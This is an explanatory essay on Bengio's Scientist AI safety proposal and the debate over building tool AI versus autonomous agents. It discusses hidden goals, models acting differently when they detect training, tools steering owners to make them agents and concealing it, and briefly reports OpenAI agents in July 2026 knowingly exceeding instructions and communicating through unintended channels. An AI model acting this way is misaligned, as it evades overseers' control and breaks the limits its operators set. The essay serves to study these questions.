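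Something still has to choose between the forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent. Bengio and colleagues leave this to separate code that follows written, audited rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The choice affects the founder just as much, but people can inspect the reason for it. Heitzig would avoid the choice by reporting a range. One version of his method gives 10 to 90 per cent here, which reports the uncertainty honestly but would hardly help the founder decide.

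### The guardrail

The separate code, called the scaffold, also handles actions such as searching or running other software. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and the scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, a rise in probability from 1 to 2 per cent is an increase of about 0.7.

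The guardrail could also check other systems. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing commercial models. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the likely effects before the agent installed it. *AI Safety* treats this forecast as one part of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

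### The safety bound

Training only approximates the posterior, so it could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this:

*ν*ₜ(*D*) ≤ *C* × *R*.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *D* | The dangerous Predictors: those that, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering |
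| *ν*ₜ(*D*) | The probability that training has produced one of them after *t* steps |
| *R* | The largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error |
| *C* | The most that training can multiply this share at any level of error |

Suppose that, at any level of error, at most one in a billion random Predictors is dangerous, and that training multiplies this share by no more than 1,000. The chance of ending up with a dangerous one is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

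The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the argument lies in the assumptions needed to make the bound small and meaningful:

- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of training error.
- Training does not concentrate on them. Consequence invariance removes any direct reason for it to do so, but accidental correlations could remain.
- Nobody has chosen the starting estimates or the data to steer the posterior towards harm.
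- The scaffold selects answers only by explicit, audited rules.
- A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers. Checking answers one at a time does not guarantee this, because many small risks can add up.

The posterior also determines which Predictors count as dangerous. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor could count as safe and still help cause the resulting harm.

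Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each miss had a 1 per cent chance and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 10,000 replies would be 10^−20,000. They call the 1 per cent illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence.

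Without independence, though, the example is much less convincing. If a single misunderstanding of how people express distress caused every miss, the chance could be close to 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a systematic misreading could be dangerous. Their argument requires such misreadings to be rare too, and they give reasons to expect this but do not measure how often they occur.

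### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a Predictor might form a hidden goal by chance, or know more than it reports. They reply that the Explainer must state its hypotheses in ordinary language, and that the probabilities of those hypotheses feed into the answer. They argue that a hidden plan would therefore either show up in the explanations or cause errors that training penalises. They concede that the network may still hold beliefs it cannot put into words. The summary of a Bengio talk in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* makes the narrower claim that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

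Another objection is that a passive predictor could not compete with agents that explore. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can run searches and use tools, as long as it does so to improve the current answer and this does not train the Predictor to bring about results.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that a system cannot tell causes from correlations without experiments or causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as the assumption that causes generally come before their effects. Past experiments also help, because a randomised trial supports causal conclusions no matter who ran it.

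The objection is stronger for questions that no past experiment answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. A person has to decide whether the question is worth an experiment.

The LessWrong post also warns that people may follow dangerous advice. If someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, one critic says the distinction between agents and predictors is too sharp. The critic gives the example of a program that rates chess moves, which is only a classifier but becomes a chess player once someone labels its outputs as moves.

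A defender of the proposal answered that how developers train a system matters more than how people use it. An agent's outputs are selected to cause an outcome, so they change if people plan to react differently, while a truthful predictor's answers stay the same except in self-fulfilling forecasts. This is a good reason to expect less manipulation from a predictor, but plans based on its answers may still be unsafe.

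### Misuse, honest mistakes and agents

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. For example, a truthful system could tell a poisoner which chemicals work. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest barring public users from asking how an expert would act, and using another copy of Scientist AI to filter harmful questions. Honest mistakes can come from too little data or computing power, and a wrong probability can harm a patient even if no hidden goal produced it.

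The exclusion of agents matters most because Bengio plans to build an agent. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that the step after the guardrail is to ask the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and to use the answers to choose actions. This agent would also carry out the actions, a step that Karnofsky's tool leaves out. Bengio believes similar mathematics can show that the agent is safe, but the July paper leaves this for future work.

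Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Wiblin reports that a version that could match the leading models would cost billions of dollars.

### Experiments so far and proposed tests

The safety paper contains no experiments. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had chosen. The models often answered perfectly.

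Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training. A model might be able to detect this, infer that it is in training, and behave differently, which is a reason to be cautious about tests of current models. The experiment does not show whether Scientist AI would work.

Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether a Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X", and whether it gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased or translated. To test the safety bound, they would create many Predictors, group them by training error and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would prove much less. If 1,000 randomly chosen Predictors were all safe, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

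### What a doctor or researcher would gain

The safety argument for Scientist AI matters little to someone who already has a narrow tool, since neither Epic's sepsis model nor AlphaFold can seek access to anything. The range of questions Scientist AI could answer would appeal to such a user more, if its probabilities proved accurate.

Scientist AI's separation of claims from facts could help with a fault in Epic's first sepsis model, which had in effect learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Scientist AI would treat a diagnosis as a clinician's judgement and infer the illness from all the evidence. It would still have little evidence about patients whose sepsis nobody had tested for. It could also estimate a patient's risk with and without an alert, which would give a doctor more information about the value of acting than a single risk score.

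The guardrail suits hospitals less well because it is designed on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis. For example, a patient could die if the system withheld a correct sepsis warning.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, but not the probability that a drug aimed at the protein will help patients. Fornasiere and colleagues give "Will this drug effectively treat this pulmonary disease?" as a question for Scientist AI. A reliable probability would help a laboratory decide which drugs to test first. If nobody has done the relevant experiments, however, even a reliable probability may be little more informative than the starting estimate.

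People who delegate work to agents might benefit more from Scientist AI. A clinic could have it estimate the risk of each prescription before another program sends the prescription to the pharmacy. Unlike a human supervisor, Scientist AI would not tire. But without the patient's health record, which Doctronic's software lacks, it could at best report that the risk was uncertain.

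## The dispute over building only tools

Bengio plans to build an agent once he has a predictor he trusts. Others want developers to stop short of powerful general agents, at least for now, and want governments to enforce that limit. Their opponents reply that, regardless of what people prefer, tools will lose to agents wherever the two compete.

### What people would give up by stopping at tools

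In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people can get almost everything they want from AI without a system that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. Many of the most capable systems are already narrow, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions. He points out that the world has plenty of physicists and biologists, so developers can give them better tools instead of building replacements. AlphaFold supports his argument, although protein structure was an unusually suitable problem.

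Aguirre's tools may act by themselves if their makers can guarantee limits on what they do. The physicist Max Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, and would make companies show with numbers that a product meets this definition before releasing it. Critics complained that an independent agent could meet it too, so the advice amounts to "build AI safely". They are right that the word "tool" is misleading here, but the proposal adds to that advice by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as the rules for aircraft and medicines do.

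Aguirre hopes that some guarantees, such as that a person can always shut a program down, can be proved mathematically. He says such proofs are now possible only for short programs and simple properties, but he expects AI to extend them. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem makes that expectation more reasonable. Someone might prove that a program halts on receiving a signal, but nobody knows how to write "does no harm" as a theorem.

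Tools would bring their own dangers. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find and persuade a team of chemists, and a capable tool might replace them. Users can also strip the safety measures from a model they can freely modify, so Aguirre wants strict limits on what developers release to the public. He gives "a clear...maybe" as his answer to whether people could manage all these dangers.

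### The cost of waiting

Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this a real drawback. He still argues for waiting, because a catastrophe could not be undone and people could build AGI later, once they learn to do it safely. He says almost everyone would still get the benefits.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million, or 7 per cent of the people now alive, would die during a ten-year delay. If AGI would have prevented all those deaths, waiting would save more lives than it lost only by cutting the risk of AGI killing everyone by more than about 7 percentage points. If AGI would have prevented a tenth of them, a cut of about 0.7 points would be enough. Counting future generations lowers the threshold further. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that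 ten years of research would not reduce it, can therefore reject Aguirre's conclusion while accepting that extinction is irreversible.

Another objection is that rivals will build AGI anyway. Tegmark replies in *The Hopium Wars*, a post criticising the idea that Western countries should try to win a race to AGI. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides would lose massively if either finished. He therefore calls the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. If the West races, he expects China to do the same and both to neglect safety.

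Tegmark's conclusion follows only if the winner could not control the AI it built. If control were likely, the contest would be an ordinary arms race, and each side would have a strong reason to compete. Some readers of the post feared permanent dictatorship more than losing control of AI. Tegmark answered that this is no reason to build a machine that neither side can control. That is a good answer to someone who shares his view of the technical problem, but governments may not.

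### Handing over control in stages

Aguirre and Tegmark are mainly concerned with future systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a case against agents that developers can already build. They arrange AI systems by how much of a program the model controls:

| Type of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
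| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | When to take each path | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to run a function | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing and running new code | Nothing |

At the first four levels, people have written the functions, so they can block messages to outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes its own code may create a way to send them that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that errors compound as the model controls more steps, and that access useful for one purpose is dangerous for another. For example, an agent given access to a bank account to pay bills can also empty the account.

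They based these conclusions on a review of products and earlier research, and did not measure how often each type of system does harm. OpenAI's agents later provided a striking example during the July 2026 break-in by finding a way to communicate that the company had not intended.

One objection to building only tools is that autonomy brings benefits. Mitchell and colleagues list some that grow with it, such as more help for the user and greater efficiency, yet they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. The Fermat project is hard to reconcile with that finding, because its agents wrote millions of lines of new code and produced something valuable. But Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that run code "beyond predefined constraints", and Lean rejected any proof that broke its rules. Enforceable limits therefore seem to matter more than who writes the code.

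Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles. People compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. This is good evidence for keeping people between a warning and a nuclear launch, but weaker evidence about agents in general, because few tasks combine such rare true alarms with such terrible consequences.

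### Agents that never compromise

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, thinks AI agents could do damage even when they work exactly as their owners intend. In a Gulf Times article, he prefers AI that advises people, partly because making decisions gives them a sense of purpose and partly because autonomous AI is more likely to replace their jobs. His most original argument is that a company could train an agent to refuse every compromise when bargaining, which few people have the nerve to do.

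Suppose two companies can share a gain of 10. If both compromise, each gets 5. If only one holds out, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. If both hold out, there is no deal and each gets nothing. Holding out is the better choice as long as fewer than 80 per cent of the other companies do it. Once 80 per cent do, 64 per cent of negotiations fail and the average company gets 1.8, instead of the 5 it would get if all compromised.

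A person advised by an AI could still decide to give way. But a manager who always followed the advice would produce the same result as an autonomous agent, and a company could also instruct its agent to accept fair offers. Acemoglu's argument is strongest where owners profit from an agent's reputation for never yielding, because they would then have a reason not to give that instruction.

### An hour of review in a ten-hour task

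Gwern Branwen's economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this rule, the steps that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. In research, for example, slow laboratory work limits the gain from speeding up the other steps.

Take a task of ten hours, one of which is human review. If AI does the other nine hours' work 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.09 hours and the whole task takes 1.09. Output rises about ninefold (10 / 1.09 = 9.2). If AI also does the review at the same speed, the task takes 0.1 hours and output rises 100-fold. In general, if review takes a share *r* of the original time and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, output rises by a factor of

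1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*).

| Human review in a ten-hour task | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 6 minutes | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The better the AI becomes, the more is lost during each hour it waits for human review. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where if a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, a faster AI could at most double the firm's trading speed.

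He adds that reviewers may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By his account, from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Similarly, in the trials with doctors, those using a language model did worse than the model alone.

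Defenders of tools reply that better ways of checking may help nearly as much as removing the person, since shortening review from an hour to six minutes achieves half of the hundredfold gain in the table. They add that review matters less when something else is slow. If the same task also needed 100 hours of laboratory work, it would take 101.1 hours with human review and 100.1 without it, a difference of 1 per cent.

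The comparison also leaves out losses from errors. Suppose each completed task earns 1 unit, one task in 100 contains a serious error, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those errors. A reviewed system completes 9.2 tasks in the time an unreviewed one completes 100.

| Cost of one serious error | Net value without review | Net value with review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 7.3 |
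| 200 | −100 | 5.5 |

Review is worth the time only if an error costs more than about 93 times what a task earns. An error in most office work probably doesn't cost that much, but one in a prescription or a change to a bank's software easily could. Branwen mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost about $440 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. He takes this as a sign that competitive firms cannot keep many people in the loop, but the case also shows how much a firm can lose without them.

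Average accuracy is a poor guide to these losses. In a paper described by Berkman Klein Center (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If an agent always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, people can do those tasks themselves, but if it fails at a random tenth, someone has to check all its work.

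### Whether agents also learn better

Branwen's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug starts to work at one of 1,000 possible doses. A researcher who always tests the middle of the remaining range can find that dose in about ten tests, while one who tests doses in random order will need about 670 on average. A tool that learns from a fixed set of data is like the second researcher, unless whoever collected the data chose well.

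AlphaGo is Branwen's main example of how much exploration can matter. It first learned to predict moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that were not in any human game. Branwen thinks exploration can also make a system safer. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a tool trained on data about their work has few examples of those mistakes to learn from and may fail badly in an unusual situation.

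However, Branwen uses "action" very broadly. He includes the attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of a neural network's input. AlphaFold 2 uses attention but only predicts protein structures. Many of the gains he lists come from choices inside a computer, and developers can get these gains without letting a system send an e-mail or prescribe a drug. AlphaGo, for example, explored a board game, where losing does no harm. His argument is stronger for knowledge that only real experiments can supply, but a person can approve those experiments, as scientists do when they test AlphaFold's predictions.

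He also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to only give information, which makes it a tool, and it can do better than a tool where acting helps.

The argument holds for the best possible agent, since adding options cannot make the best option worse. But training may not find that agent. Branwen says the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

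Suppose giving advice is worth 5 each time. Acting is worth either 8 or 0 each time, with equal probability, and one try reveals which. If there is only one occasion, advice is better because acting is worth 4 on average. With two or more, trying the action is better on average, because the agent can return to giving advice if the action fails. If a failed try is worth −100 instead of 0, trying is better on average only when there are more than 35 occasions. If a failure prevents all further action and advice, giving advice is better for any number of occasions, because over *n* occasions acting is worth an average of 4*n* and advice is worth 5*n*.

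The proof therefore doesn't apply to irreversible mistakes, which are the ones that worry Aguirre. It is also about performance rather than control. An agent that can behave like a tool may not do so when its user wants it to, and many of OpenAI's agents in July knowingly exceeded their instructions.

### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that even a system that only makes plans may not remain a tool. If someone asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the available resources, those resources include the system itself, which may be the most capable thing its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan might then be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal".

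The plan could be less explicit. It might involve copying the software into another program, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would let the tool control events without taking any action itself.

One commenter replied that a tool given a limited instruction, such as to do one thing and then stop, would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan may still create an agent. Another commenter thought that developers would build advanced tools by gradually improving earlier ones that had never behaved this way, and that Armstrong was speculating about undefined systems. Armstrong conceded that his example was a toy one and that working out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

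His argument applies only to systems that make plans. Epic's sepsis model cannot recommend anything, and AlphaFold cannot propose a new use for itself. But a general language model asked how to run a business might well recommend an agent, and that advice could be honest and useful. The owner can still refuse, but will be tempted to accept for the reasons in Branwen's economic argument. Armstrong's more worrying suggestion is that the tool might hide this part of its plan, which would require it to have preferences about the outcome. Bengio's predictor is an attempt to build a general system without such preferences.

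### Many bounded services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the assumption that very capable AI has to be a single agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. Lee (2021) explains in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* that each service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in a bounded time. A service may be superhuman at its task, and the collection is general, although no single service needs to be.

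A drug project might use one service to search the literature, another to predict protein structures and a third to design molecules. Developers could add more services until AI had automated nearly every step. Drexler's model is less restrictive than Karnofsky's idea of a tool because it allows some services to act, but no service would have an open-ended goal.

A person or program still has to connect the services. If a project has 20 hand-offs and a person spends three minutes on each, the project still needs an hour of review. Software could manage the hand-offs instead, but it may then begin to resemble the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Services are also less convenient for delegating an open-ended job, such as "make me money".

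Drexler's proposal also depends on the bounds holding. The OpenAI agents in July each had a single task and a limited budget, but many of them worked together anyway. The proposal therefore still requires containment, though a service that cannot write code or reach a network would be much easier to contain than those agents were.

Law could protect bounded services from faster competitors. If every company must keep a reviewer, none loses customers to a rival without one. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says "the pressure will always be there". Utah's willingness to suspend its rules for software that prescribes medication is an example of that pressure. American device law instead encourages review, since it exempts some software if a professional can review the basis of its advice.

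### What companies have adopted so far

Branwen predicts that people will systematically prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools. According to Branwen, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits Branwen's prediction better in software than in medicine.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September 2026. The figure comes from one company using a product it sells. It counts code the same way whether an engineer reads every line or nobody reads it, so it does not measure how often people let AI act without approval. The developers interviewed in 2025 varied how closely they reviewed code according to what it was for.

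In medicine, the Peterson Health Technology Institute found in 2026 that most commercial products were still assistive or semi-autonomous. Doctronic's doctors were still approving every renewal seven months into the pilot. AlphaFold's database, which takes no actions, has more than three million users.

Agents seem to be spreading fastest where people can test the work quickly and undo mistakes, and where no regulator has to approve their use. That is consistent with Branwen's economic argument if it includes the harm from errors. But his prediction is hard to refute, because he can attribute slow adoption to law or fear. Vara's mammogram software offers a fairer test. If screening programmes were allowed to use it without radiologists and still paid them to read every image, that would be evidence against his prediction.

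### Institutions as the slowest step

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think both sides pay too much attention to what AI can do. The three expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but say the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

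Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where clinical trials would take years even if AI discovered drugs much faster, because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether testing can be made quicker, for instance by doing more of it on computers, rather than concluding that progress must be slow. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the slowest step would save more time than removing a reviewer from a fast one.

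They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Their examples of resistance that harms the public are opposition to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They doubt that agents can yet do open-ended research, because in their own tests expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. To manage the risks, they would rely on many defences, above all making society more resilient, rather than mainly on slowing AI down.

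Slow institutions give people time to adapt to products, but they offer less protection from what happens inside an AI company. OpenAI's July agents mostly ran on a research model with no customers, and they did damage without any hospital or court having to adopt it. A company that uses its own agents to write its own code can also change its procedures much faster than a health service can. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure it. This is sensible because the bottlenecks they describe are likely to be weakest there.

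### Completing a task and governing a society

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued publicly about the same question. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They consider it irrational or even unethical to keep people in charge once an AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, which resembles the argument for self-driving cars.

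Mills reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that he favoured letting AI make decisions when lives or safety are at stake, but that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

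Amodei responded the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a particular task from start to finish. His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He thought greater autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases.

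Amodei would consider slowing or stopping some uses of AI, including those that threaten severe job losses and those that let AI help build its successors without adequate supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. Axios, which published both of Mills's articles, stood by its reporting. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

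His distinction separates some cases well. A self-driving car takes thousands of actions without approval, but people still decide where it goes and set the traffic laws. Aguirre could accept such a car too, because it is autonomous but narrow. The two disagree more about AI that does any job a person can do, which Aguirre would not build even if each job were harmless.

Other cases are harder to classify. Software that ranks patients for scarce organs completes a task, but its rankings also determine who lives. If a government followed an AI's advice on every budget, the AI would in effect govern even though officials signed each document, much as Armstrong warned. In a 2024 essay that Mills cites, Amodei imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. That is closer to governing than to driving a car, although he presented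 it as only one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to replace people with machines, and that people would refuse if asked. The second claim is a prediction, and voters might well accept automation in one job and reject it in another. But he identifies a gap in Amodei's position. Companies could use AI to take over most work one task at a time without any democratic decision, and that would change society as much as many laws do.
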